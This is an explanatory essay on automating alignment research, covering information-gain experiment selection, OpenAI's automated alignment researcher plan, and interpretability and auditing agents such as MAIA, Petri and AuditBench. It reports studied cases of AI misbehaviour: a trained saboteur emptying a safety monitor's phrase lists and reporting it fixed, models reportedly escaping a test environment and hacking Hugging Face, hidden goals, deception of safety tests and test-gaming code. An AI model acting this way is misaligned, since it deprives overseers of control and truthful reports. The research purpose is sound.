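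A positive result from experiment A raises the probability of approval-seeking from 0.5 to 0.9, and a negative result lowers it to 0.1. Either result leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so A yields 0.53 bits of information. A result from experiment B moves the probability only to 0.6 or 0.4, which leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty, so B yields 0.03 bits.

| | Cost in GPU-hours | Expected information gain | Bits per GPU-hour |
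|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.53 bits | 0.027 |
| B | 1 | 0.029 bits | 0.029 |
| 20 independent runs of B | 20 | 0.42 bits | 0.021 |

A single run of B yields slightly more bits per GPU-hour than A. But 20 runs of B yield only 0.42 bits, less than 20 × 0.029 = 0.58, because the later runs partly repeat what the earlier ones showed. A laboratory with 20 GPU-hours should therefore run A. A program that always picked the experiment with the most bits per GPU-hour would start with B, leaving 19 hours, which is too few to run A.

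Ignoring compute is no better. A program that always picked the experiment with the largest gain would choose A even if it took 200 GPU-hours, although 200 runs of B would yield at least 0.98 bits.

The formula also identifies uninformative experiments. Suppose a safe model passes a safety test with probability 0.95, and a deceptive model that recognises the test also passes with probability 0.95. The test then yields 0 bits about which model the laboratory has, however few resources it uses. This is a serious problem for the question about superintelligence, because a predictor can rank the available tests but can't make any of them informative.

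Nobody can list every possible experiment, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a generator that suggests informative ones more often. A second network estimates the information gain for the generator, and it can learn from simulated results. The training program picks an experiment and a theory, has the predictor simulate a result as if the theory were true, and calculates

log₂ [P(result | theory) / P(result)].

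For experiment A and the approval theory, this is log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 for a positive result and log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 for a negative one. Their average, weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, is 0.53 bits, the same as before. The generator can therefore learn to suggest experiments without acting on the world, but it will learn the wrong lessons if the predictor's simulated results are unrealistic.

### Who looks ahead

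The example needed a plan for the whole budget. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that choosing the most informative next experiment can be a mistake when another would make better experiments possible later. In the sycophancy project, writing a more accurate scoring program provides no information about why the chatbot agrees with people, so a rule that considers only the next step would assign it no value, even though it might improve every later experiment.

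A person could do this planning. Comparing A with 20 runs of B takes a few minutes, and the person can also consider things the formula leaves out, such as a conference deadline or the chance that the retrained chatbot will be useful for another project.

A scaffold could instead search through plans. With ten experiments and two possible results for each, every step has 20 branches, so a five-step plan involves 20⁵ = 3.2 million sequences of choices and results. An ordinary computer can handle these if the probabilities come from a simple formula. If each sequence requires several calls to a large predictor, the search may cost more than running the experiments. A ten-step plan would involve about 10 trillion sequences.

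The remaining option is to train the model to plan. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* does this by rewarding a language model for the information it gathers over a series of questions, and reports that the skill carries over to new subjects. This is much faster than searching every branch, but it rewards the model for the results of its choices, which is a step towards an agent. A laboratory could keep the honest predictor separate and train only the planner this way, but it would then have to trust a planner whose reasons for choosing an experiment might be hard to inspect.

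### Is the loop an agent?

A scaffold that asks a predictor for the most informative experiment, runs that experiment and includes the result in the next question acts on the world to reach a goal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that a loop of this general kind distinguishes an agent from a fixed workflow, and that even rule-based automation can have one. Raymond D, an online commenter on proposals for non-agentic AI, argues that people can easily turn a question-answering system into an agent by accident. The commenter thinks such proposals do reduce agency but draw too sharp a line between agents and other systems.

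Bengio and colleagues warn that a loop like this can turn a predictor into an agent, yet the research cycle in their 2025 paper also adds each experiment's result to the predictor's data. The main difference is that people run the experiments, and a laboratory could automate that step.

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues answered the objection more directly. They accept that a competitive system may have to run experiments and adapt to the results, but say that explicit, audited scaffold code or people can supply the agency, and that the predictor inside can still be honest. They would let the predictor use tools only to answer the current question more accurately, provided that training never rewards it for using them to steer the world. A learned component that selects the tool calls should also aim for better predictions.

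They also state that their guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". LawZero says it is now researching agentic extensions. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio described a predictor with no memory between questions, but he already hoped to use it eventually as a foundation for safe agents.

Putting the agency in code works well when the code contains the rule for making decisions. If a loop chooses experiments by expected information gain, a reviewer can read the hypotheses, permitted experiments, budget and formula, and get a fair idea of what the system might do. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a more ambitious scaffold that receives a goal, develops a plan and proposes actions such as deploying a software patch. The plan would have to come from a model, so a reviewer could read all of the scaffold's code and still know very little about the plan.

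Even a simple rule that counts any drop in uncertainty as information could lead a program to tamper with what it is meant to predict. If the question is how often a chatbot will agree with users next month, for example, retraining the chatbot to contradict everybody would make the answer almost certain. Bengio and colleagues recognised this danger in 2025 and suggested excluding such tampering from the permitted experiments. That is easy with a fixed list of ten experiments, but much harder when a program generates new ones.

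Agency comes in degrees. A predictor in a loop has more of it than a predictor alone but could still have much less than an agent that sets its own subgoals. For safety, the important questions are which actions the scaffold can take and whether people can read the rule that selects them.

### Fixed loops on scientific problems

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on published biology data. Each hypothesis was a specific claim, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a line of cancer cells. A model was given up to 16 results from related experiments and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Half the claims were true, so always answering 0.5 would give a Brier score of 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not score significantly better than this. Igoe and colleagues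 then trained a small open model to give accurate probabilities, and the best version of the trained model, Ibis0, scored 0.177.

The test of experiment selection began with the results of 16 experiments hidden, and the system chose which to reveal. For each candidate experiment, a second trained model simulated one result that supported the claim the experiment directly tested and one that didn't. Ibis0 estimated how likely each kind of result was and how that result would change the probability of the main hypothesis. A program then calculated each experiment's expected information gain and picked the experiment with the highest.

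| How the system chose the first experiment | Average information gained |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.023 bits |
| By asking a language model to choose | At most 0.062 bits |
| By expected information gain, with example results from the training data | 0.131 bits |
| By expected information gain, with simulated results | 0.155 bits |

Ibis0 was no better than the other models when asked to choose an experiment directly. Its probabilities helped only when a program used them in the formula. This is good evidence for dividing the work between a predictor and a fixed rule.

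The advantage is probably smaller than the table suggests, because the loop chose experiments that it expected to change Ibis0's beliefs, and Igoe and colleagues measured the information gained with a version of Ibis0. They also measured how quickly belief in the correct answer rose. By that second measure, the loop needed roughly 30–40% fewer experiments than random choice but only slightly outperformed Claude Opus 5. The method also treats every experiment as requiring the same resources, so it would lead to the mistake with the 200-hour version of A.

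A fixed loop can also include a language model that suggests new hypotheses. Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, had Claude Opus 5.5 propose equations that might describe a system. A numerical program fitted the equations to the data, calculated how well the data supported each one, and chose the next experiment. For example, two equations for how a drug slows an enzyme might fit the early measurements equally well but predict different results when the experimenter adds a large amount of the molecule that the enzyme acts on. After each experiment, the program sent the model the updated probabilities and each equation's errors, and the model proposed new equations.

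On four sets of simulated problems, including enzyme reactions and laws of motion, this loop made more accurate final predictions than agents that used the same language model. In a separate test of where the gains came from, Yuh and colleagues gave Claude 20 observations and 12 candidate equations, one of which was correct. Compared with Claude's direct predictions, error was 39% lower when Claude chose an equation and its parameters, 63% lower when Claude chose the equation and the program fitted the parameters, and 79% lower when the program did both. The program identified the correct equation more often than Claude overall, but less often on two of the four sets.

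Neither study ran a new laboratory experiment. In the biology study, people had already collected the data, removed results that were probably technical errors, and decided what would count as support for each hypothesis. In the simulations, the researchers specified which conditions the program could change and what it could measure. Neither loop involved a crashed training run, which a research agent would have to diagnose and repair.

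The biology method also relied on 32,000 training examples in each of three fields. When Igoe and colleagues trained a version on two fields and tested it on the third, its probabilities stayed on a sensible scale, but it lost much of its ability to distinguish true hypotheses from false ones. Alignment research is unlikely to have that many settled questions to learn from. The equation method doesn't need such a collection, so it may suit a narrow empirical question, such as how a chatbot's rate of agreement changes with the amount of human feedback in its training. But many alignment hypotheses can't be written as equations that predict a measurement.

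A more general problem is that the formula uses only the hypotheses already on the list. In one run of the equation study, the correct equation was added only after nine observations. In the sycophancy project, a loop limited to the two original explanations would keep running experiments to separate them and might never open a transcript and find the scoring error. Checking for large prediction errors might not reveal the error either, because the false totals fit the approval theory quite well.

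A laboratory could reduce this problem by always including the hypothesis that the measurement is faulty. Suppose the probability of a fault is 5%, and reading some transcripts would reveal an existing fault 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. Reading them would yield about 0.24 bits about whether the measurement works, roughly eight times what a run of B yields about the chatbot. A fixed loop that weighted both questions equally would read the transcripts before running B. But the loop can select that check only after somebody has thought of the possible fault and a way to detect it.

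## OpenAI's plan for an automated alignment researcher

A loop that follows a fixed rule still needs someone to think of the hypotheses and checks. In March 2022, Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, proposed that AI should eventually do this thinking too. He called his goal a minimal viable product for alignment, after the start-up term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. This would be an AI system just capable and aligned enough to speed up the work of aligning more capable systems.

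Leike aimed this low because he thought a permanent solution to the alignment problem might be beyond human researchers. They might only need to align a system about as good at research as they were, which could then help align its successor. This system wouldn't have to be smarter than the best experts, since it could work faster and try more ideas in parallel. Leike imagined picking the best of a hundred, or a million, alignment ideas written by a future language model. He thought the system could be very helpful without acting in the real world, and even without revealing everything it knew.

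Leike also saw a drawback, which was that a system that could do a lot of empirical alignment research could probably speed up the building of more powerful AI, because the daily work is so similar. He expected companies to automate that work anyway.

### Why language models looked suitable

Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu set out OpenAI's version that August in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). OpenAI would train models on human feedback, train them to help people evaluate other models, and train them to do alignment research. Human researchers would gradually move from producing research to reviewing it.

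The post argues that language models suit this work because they have already been trained on a great deal of text about human values, and because many alignment tasks consist of writing text or code. It also says that "they aren't independent agents and thus don't pursue their own goals in the world". That describes models "out of the box", but OpenAI planned to train them much further. It wanted systems that could eventually conceive, implement and study new alignment techniques, which covers nearly every stage of a research project. The post gives no evidence that a model would still lack goals after that training. One of the systems it names as a foundation, WebGPT, already used a web browser.

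### The Superalignment team

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to pursue this idea, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. It planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

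The team planned to train the researcher with scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people evaluate work too difficult for them to judge alone. It would then search the trained model for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

Leike explained the plan that month in Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview. He wanted to know within two years which techniques to use, and to have the automated researcher mostly finished within three. That would leave about a year to use it on superintelligence. The team had about 20 people, and he doubted it would ever exceed 100, because he expected the growth to come from millions of virtual researchers instead.

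Leike divided alignment research into two kinds of work. The first is ordinary machine learning, such as writing the code for an experiment, running it and looking at the results, which he expected the field as a whole to automate. The second includes deciding which experiments would improve scalable oversight, or what to do after finishing a paper. Experts disagree about these decisions, and he saw automating them as his team's job.

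Leike wanted AI to do 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks. If those are shares of researchers' time, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 100 or 1,000 times. If people only chose what to do next, and this had taken 5% of their time, the limit would be 20 times. To meet Leike's target, AI would therefore have to exercise research taste as well as write the code.

Even so, Leike said that long-run goals were "not needed at all". A model could receive a new paper and suggest further experiments, and it would only need to do well over the next few thousand tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). A second call to a model could write the code, and a third could interpret the results. A general recipe would then combine these small tasks, as in Auto-GPT, an early scaffold that let a model pursue a goal by prompting itself repeatedly.

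Filan objected that choosing the next experiment requires knowing the larger aim. Leike replied that people could put the aim in the prompt. In training, they would reward a suggestion if it looked better than anything they could have thought of, without waiting years to learn whether it helped to align superintelligence. Byrnes's objection applies here, since the reviewer has to recognise a good step without seeing where it leads. Leike accepted that a model trained this way might be less capable than one rewarded for final results. He thought the loss was tolerable because an internal research assistant, unlike a commercial chatbot, doesn't have to compete for customers. But the assistant does have to keep pace with the AI systems it is supposed to make safe, and a company might train those for final results.

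His answer also concerns only what training rewards. With a scaffold like Auto-GPT in charge, the combined system would still be an agent.

### Is evaluating research easier than producing it?

The plan relies on people being able to recognise good alignment research that they couldn't have produced. Leike defended this assumption to Rob Wiblin, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He said that computer scientists generally believe some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find, that choosing a good smartphone is easier than building one, and that employers can judge work they couldn't do themselves. He thought evaluating scientific research was also easier than doing it, although he accepted that reviewers sometimes make mistakes.

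These comparisons are weaker than they look, because the owner of a bad phone notices its faults within days and an employer eventually sees whether a project succeeds. A flaw in a method for aligning superintelligence might not show until somebody uses the method on a superintelligence. Leike himself noted that fake research has sometimes gone undetected for decades.

Evaluation can also be much easier than generation but still not accurate enough. Suppose that 1% of a model's ideas are good, and that a reviewer accepts 90% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 ideas, the reviewer accepts 90 good ones and 495 bad ones, so only 15% of the accepted ideas are good. Generating a million ideas wouldn't change that share. For 90% of the accepted ideas to be good, the reviewer could accept only about one in every thousand bad ideas. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate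 why Leike's million ideas would help only a reviewer who very rarely accepts bad ones.

Leike also argued that if people can't recognise a good alignment proposal even with AI assistance, they can't safely adopt one from a human either. That is true, and it makes evaluation a problem for the whole field. But human researchers produce far fewer proposals than automated ones would, and reviewers have less reason to suspect them of planting errors.

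OpenAI's remedy was to help the reviewers. It reported that in one experiment, people who read a model's criticisms of a summary found 50% more flaws on average. This is encouraging, but summaries are easy to check because the reader can compare them with the original text.

Filan worried that a model might learn to write criticisms that merely sound good, and that people relying on it would get better at approving things that sound good. Leike agreed that this was a central problem and proposed a way to measure part of it. Researchers insert a subtle flaw into a piece of work. They train one copy of a model to tell the flawed version from the original, and have another copy list the problems it finds. If the first copy identifies the flawed version 90% of the time but the second mentions the flaw only 60% of the time, the model can detect many flaws that it doesn't report.

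A small gap would make it less likely that a model was hiding sabotage. It wouldn't reveal mistakes that the model also fails to detect, which may be the most common kind in conceptual research.

### Would a useful system already be dangerous?

In its 2022 post, OpenAI acknowledged the most serious objection, that the least capable models that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous unless people had properly aligned them. If so, AI would provide little help with the problem. Filan told Leike that an alignment researcher has to be creative, plan towards a goal and understand very well how AI systems go wrong, and asked what would be left for a system with those abilities to solve if people could already make it safe.

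Leike answered the last part by distinguishing human-level AI from superintelligence. People can still partly follow the work of a system about as smart as they are, so he thought current methods might extend to it. He didn't know how to align something vastly smarter, and suspected that nobody alive could work it out. Aligning one successor at a time makes each step smaller, but Wiblin pointed out that an error in an early model could pass to all the later ones.

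Leike said nobody knew in what order models would acquire different skills. He proposed measuring how useful a model was for alignment research and comparing this with how well it could deceive people or copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to an outside computer. A model could be creative without being good at escaping, and he thought language models were already more creative than most people.

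Wiblin asked what would happen if escaping turned out to be the easier skill. Leike said ordinary security could make escape harder, but that people would eventually need evidence that the model wasn't trying to escape. He was optimistic that models would do a lot of useful work first, but he gave little argument for this.

By 2026, it was still unclear whether AI would become useful for alignment research before it became dangerous. Agents were running useful alignment experiments, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* recounts that OpenAI's models had also escaped a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This doesn't prove Leike wrong, because breaking into another company's systems is different from copying one's own weights. It does show that models can be useful and dangerous at the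 same time.

Another objection was that a deceptive model could make the effort appear to succeed. Leike considered measuring a model's alignment a bigger problem than improving it. His team planned to train a model to pursue a harmless secret goal, such as running a Python command that does nothing, and see whether the team's tests exposed it. The team would also keep some tools for inspecting a model's internals out of training, since a model trained to pass an inspection may learn to defeat it. These are sensible tests, though a model that researchers train to deceive may be easier to catch than one that becomes deceptive on its own.

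Leike had two replies to the worry that the system would also speed up the development of more powerful AI. First, training a new large model takes months, during which people could use the existing one for alignment. Second, if both fields benefited equally, alignment would gain more because it was so much smaller. The second reply depends on what "equally" means. If there are 50 alignment researchers and 1,000 other AI researchers, giving each group 10,000 virtual colleagues makes them nearly equal in size, but making everybody ten times more productive leaves alignment a twentieth as large. How a company divides its computing power determines which case it ends up closer to, so the promised 20% was an important part of the plan.

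The help might also arrive too late. The team had fine-tuned GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, on alignment data and found that it was not very useful for research. Leike said his team would do much the same work even if automation came late, because better alignment methods would at least let people control more capable systems before something went badly wrong.

### From small tasks to autonomous agents

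The Superalignment team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had at times struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month to keep working on automated alignment research. The team had published work on using weak models to supervise stronger ones, but it never built the automated researcher, so its end is poor evidence about whether the plan could have worked.

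The technology was already moving away from the arrangement Leike described. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), now OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that OpenAI became confident in mid-2023, about when the Superalignment team began, that it could scale up reasoning models. These models are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of thought before they answer. Pachocki writes that they can operate computers, collaborate with each other and carry out research projects. In 2023, Leike called it "very unclear" whether rewarding individual steps would keep up with rewarding final results. Companies have since relied heavily on rewarding final results for tasks with checkable answers.

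In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two targets: an automated research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* (IBTimes UK) reports that the intern was to run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs and that Altman warned OpenAI might "totally fail". *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) describes Pachocki's vision of systems that work indefinitely and coherently, as people do, and amount to a research laboratory inside a data centre. Such systems would work over a much longer horizon than Leike's few thousand tokens.

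### The plans in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached the intern target by its own measurements. The automated researcher it wants by 2028 would advance both deep learning and alignment under human supervision. Infobae's *OpenAI emplea en los trabajos sobre la seguridad de la IA* (2026) reports that people at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. The 2028 system would take over part of this work. Fortune (2026) describes it as able to set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

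OpenAI has also widened the planned researcher's job to cover machine learning as well as alignment. Leike had told Wiblin in 2023 that his team was not trying to build an excellent machine learning researcher, because others would do that anyway and it wouldn't particularly favour alignment. According to Fortune, some people hope that a system that does both will make a breakthrough in alignment while helping to build its successors, but many safety experts fear that process. Alignment would benefit only to the extent that OpenAI assigned the system to alignment work and could check the results.

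Anthropic has been more openly worried about the pace than OpenAI. Engadget reports that it has called on the industry to slow down before AI can develop its own successor. Its co-founder Jack Clark nevertheless sees about a 60% chance that AI will conduct independent research and development by the end of 2028, according to IBTimes UK, so the two companies' expectations are fairly similar.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, cites Leike and Sutskever's 2023 plan but applies the idea more narrowly. It uses agents that search the literature, propose a training method and test it. They work only on problems such as sycophancy and deception, where public benchmarks can score the result. The study chose benchmarks for convenience and for safety, because they don't share a human reviewer's blind spots, although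 an agent may still find a way to game them. It leaves out hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example it gives is scalable oversight, the method that Leike's team was relying on to supervise its automated researcher.

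## Automated interpretability and model auditing

Shortly before announcing the Superalignment team, OpenAI automated one narrow job in alignment research: inspecting a model's neurons. Interpretability researchers look inside a model to find out how it produces its answers, and they often start with single neurons. A neuron is a small unit that produces a number, its activation, for each piece of text the model reads. People used to inspect neurons by hand, which is far too slow for a model with billions of parameters.

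### Explaining neurons with a fixed pipeline

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a much older model. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* describes the three steps that the researchers ran on each neuron:

1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with the neuron's activations and writes a short explanation. One example from InfoQ (2023) is that the neuron finds "phrases related to community".
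2. GPT-4 receives an explanation and predicts how strongly a neuron that fits it would activate.
3. The explanation gets a score for how closely the predicted activations match the real ones.

None of this needs an agent. GPT-4 proposes a hypothesis, but it doesn't choose the neuron, the passages or the test.

The vast majority of explanations scored badly, and people wrote better ones. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI found most of those neurons uninteresting.

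A bad explanation can also get a high score. OpenAI's example is a neuron that activates on full stops. It might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. Both explanations predict the same activations, so they would get the same score. To tell them apart, someone would have to change the neuron's output and see what happened to the rest of the model.

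OpenAI raised the scores by having GPT-4 suggest possible counterexamples and then revise its explanation based on the neuron's activations on them. Even with this small experiment, the procedure is still a fixed loop.

### Letting the model choose its experiments

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) went further and let a model design its own tests. The agent, MAIA, uses GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, to study neurons in image-recognition models. MAIA often begins with the 15 images that activate a neuron most. If these show bow ties, it can generate pictures of a dog and a child wearing bow ties, or edit a photograph to replace the bow tie with a plain shirt, and measure how the activation changes. It writes the code for each test and decides when it has enough evidence.

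To check MAIA's descriptions, Rott Shaham and colleagues built artificial neurons whose behaviour they knew, such as one that responds to a dog only when there is also a leash. Human judges compared pairs of descriptions with the known behaviour. They preferred MAIA's description to that of MILAN, a specialised labelling model from 2022, 73% of the time, and to that of human experts using the same tools as MAIA 53% of the time.

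MILAN labels a neuron in a single pass from its top images, so MAIA's advantage may come from its experiments. It may also come from GPT-4V, a newer and more general model that might have beaten MILAN in a single pass too. Rott Shaham and colleagues ran a better test by removing MAIA's ability to create images and leaving it with only the top 15 images. Its descriptions became less accurate but were still useful, which suggests that the experiments accounted for part of MAIA's accuracy.

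MAIA also helped repair a classifier that had learned to recognise dog breeds partly by their backgrounds. It tested 50 neurons and selected 22 that seemed to respond to the dog itself. A classifier built on those 22 was right 83.7% of the time when the backgrounds changed, compared with 73.1% for the original. A standard statistical rule that also picked 22 neurons reached 75.7% using the same misleading data, and 86.5% using data in which breeds and backgrounds were balanced. The agent's experiments were therefore a good substitute for balanced data, which the researchers had withheld and which often doesn't exist in alignment research.

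MAIA still needed people to steer it away from confirmation bias and from conclusions based on a few images. One of its tools passes images to a fresh copy of GPT-4V that hasn't been given the current hypothesis. Researchers continue to use MAIA for routine labelling. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a version that must conclude after 25 rounds.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison missing from the MAIA study, using Claude Opus 4.1 in both arrangements. The task was to explain the parts of a circuit, a group of components in a language model that together do a job. One circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

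The agent started with some measurements for each component, listed three to five hypotheses, chose further experiments and repeated this until it was satisfied. For an experiment, it could write a new sentence in which both people did something, or replace a component's output with its output from a different sentence. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. In the fixed pipeline, a program ran all the tools on ten sentences, using randomly chosen sentences for the replacements, and Claude explained the component in one pass.

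GPT-5 then matched the explanations to those that human researchers had published for six circuits. The agent and the pipeline performed about equally well. This is the most direct evidence in interpretability that agency may add little, but the test had serious flaws. Claude showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published analyses and could guess others from superficial clues, which would help both the agent and the pipeline and hide any benefit from running experiments. Some of the published answers were also doubtful. One paper had labelled a component as attending to the previous token, but Haklay and colleagues found that this token received the most attention in only 42% of 150 examples. An agent that discovered this would get a lower score for disagreeing with the paper.

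Haklay and colleagues propose a different test of whether components with supposedly similar functions are interchangeable. This test would not depend on published answers, and it would make repeating the comparison on unexplained circuits more useful.

### Searching for a hidden goal

Auditing is more open-ended than explaining a component. An auditor has to find out whether a model does anything its developers should worry about, without knowing what to look for. Researchers test auditors by training a flaw into a model and asking the auditors to find it.

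*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) described a flawed model that tried to do whatever it believed would be rated highly by reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. Three of four human teams discovered this. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an AI agent's work on the same problem. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one investigation, it used the interpretability tools to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model.

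A single investigator found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Anthropic then ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

Extra attempts could explain this entire gain. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.13, the chance of at least one success is about 43% in four attempts (1 − 0.87⁴) and about 75% in ten. Something still has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, and the agent that combined the findings may have helped mainly by doing that. It may also have pieced together partial clues, but the two success rates don't show how much this helped.

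The human teams' success rate was higher, though four teams are too few for a precise comparison. Anthropic developed and tested the investigator agent on the same problem, so its success rate on a new problem may be lower than 42%. The agent also lost track of its progress during long investigations in ways that a person wouldn't.

Two other agents had narrower tasks. One received the name of a behaviour and built a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test correctly distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of conversations in parallel to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten implanted behaviours, but a person had to read the many transcripts it produced. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the agents seem to have been most reliable when people had already decided what to look for.

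### How Petri works

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source auditing tool in which people decide what to test. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, which describes in ordinary language a situation and the behaviour to test. An *auditor* model creates the situation and talks with the *target*, the model under test. The auditor can write the target's instructions, invent tools and fake their results, write the first words of the target's reply, or return to an earlier point and try something else. A *judge* model then scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user. The researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores and revises the seed instruction.

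For the sycophancy project, a seed instruction might be for the auditor to pose as a doctor who holds a false belief about a drug. After the target replies, the auditor would rewind the conversation and attribute the same belief to an absent colleague instead. A few hundred variants could run at once.

The auditor acts as an agent only within one conversation, on a question someone else chose. Anthropic found that models were good at producing variations on an existing seed but poor at inventing realistic scenarios or research directions from scratch. Researchers also did much of the interpretation. After reading Petri transcripts in which models reported their employers' wrongdoing to outsiders, researchers thought of four possible causes and designed experiments to tell them apart. In one experiment, the supposed wrongdoing was dumping clean water into the ocean, and models still sometimes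 reported it.

One experiment on whether models rely on their written reasoning took more than an afternoon to build by hand and about 15 minutes to recreate with Petri. Part of the saving must come from reusing an existing design. The seed instructions also specified nearly every step, including when to return to an earlier point, so the auditor was following a script. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the value of a flexible tool than for the value of an AI that takes initiative.

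The scores depend on the judge. When Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seeds, it used five models as both auditors and judges and averaged the scores from all 25 auditor-judge pairs. GPT-5 gave OpenAI's models lower misalignment scores than the other judges did, and o4-mini scored every model too leniently. A target model may also detect that the situation is artificial and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against this, along with 70 new scenarios.

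Petri is now a routine part of safety testing. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and lists it among the tools for measuring the failures that automated researchers try to train away. Meridian Labs worked with the UK's AI Security Institute to develop *Inspect Petri*, a version with more than 170 seeds.

### An audit that needed a person

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's own audits would catch a model trying to harm the company. The test included three models they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two they had not. When asked to fix a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur emptied the monitor's lists of suspicious phrases to search for and reported that the monitor was working again.

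An internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. Bowman, who does this job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to classify the five models blind, and he got all five right. The automated reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs.

The auditor had found the evidence for the other two, and the judge had almost always flagged it in the individual transcripts. The evidence disappeared when the program averaged the scores and summarised the transcripts. If ten transcripts out of 2,000 score 10 instead of 2, for example, the average rises by only 0.04. Bowman found the sabotage by opening the high-scoring transcripts.

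A more autonomous agent might have done the same, but so might a simple rule that sends the most alarming transcripts to a second judge. The rule would have had to handle many false leads, because even the two benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models. The saboteurs were also easier to catch because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing.

### Agents with scripted tools

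In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied models that did hide their behaviour. They trained 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 flaws, then trained them not to confess. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, examined each version 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. Each run ended with up to ten guesses at the flaw and counted as a success if any was right.

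With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Sheshadri and colleagues then gave it three ways of getting a model to talk outside its usual role:

- supplying the first words of its reply
- having it write the user's next message
- having it continue plain text with no chat format.

The investigator did no better when it had to use these techniques on its own, with success rates between 34.5% and 35.0%. Success rose to 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% respectively when a scripted tool had a second model write a varied batch of prompts, ran them all and returned the results.

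One flawed model praised the work of Anthropic researchers but treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this by talking to the model. When the scripted tool had the model write users' messages, many of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic, because such people had appeared in its training data. The investigator then compared the model's replies to people from different companies, and found the flaw in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

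The script chose the prompts, but the agent still had to notice the clue and think of the comparison. This worked better than leaving both jobs to the agent, partly because the agent underused its tools. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue plain text, it never tried. But the script also supplied more attempts. Sheshadri and colleagues limited each investigation to 25,000 tokens of the agent's own writing and didn't count tool output, so a scripted tool gave the agent far more evidence within the same limit.

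Better evidence didn't always help the investigator. One model cheated on programming problems by writing answers that fitted only the test cases. When an interpretability tool pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code. The investigator had the clue but couldn't form the right hypothesis, a failure of research taste that no script for generating prompts would fix. On the hardest models to audit, which had learned their flaws from example conversations and received the stronger training against confessing, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

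### Agency, more attempts or better models

| System | Who chose the question | Who chose the next experiment | How long it ran | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 explaining neurons | Researchers | Researchers, in advance | Three steps per neuron | A comparison of GPT-4's predictions with real activations |
| MAIA | Researchers | The agent | Until it had an answer; 25 rounds at most in *AnyBottle* | Human judges for artificial neurons; activations on new images for real ones |
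| Circuit pipeline | Researchers | Researchers, in advance | One pass per component | GPT-5, using published explanations |
| Circuit agent | Researchers | The agent | 4.5 rounds per component on average | GPT-5, using published explanations |
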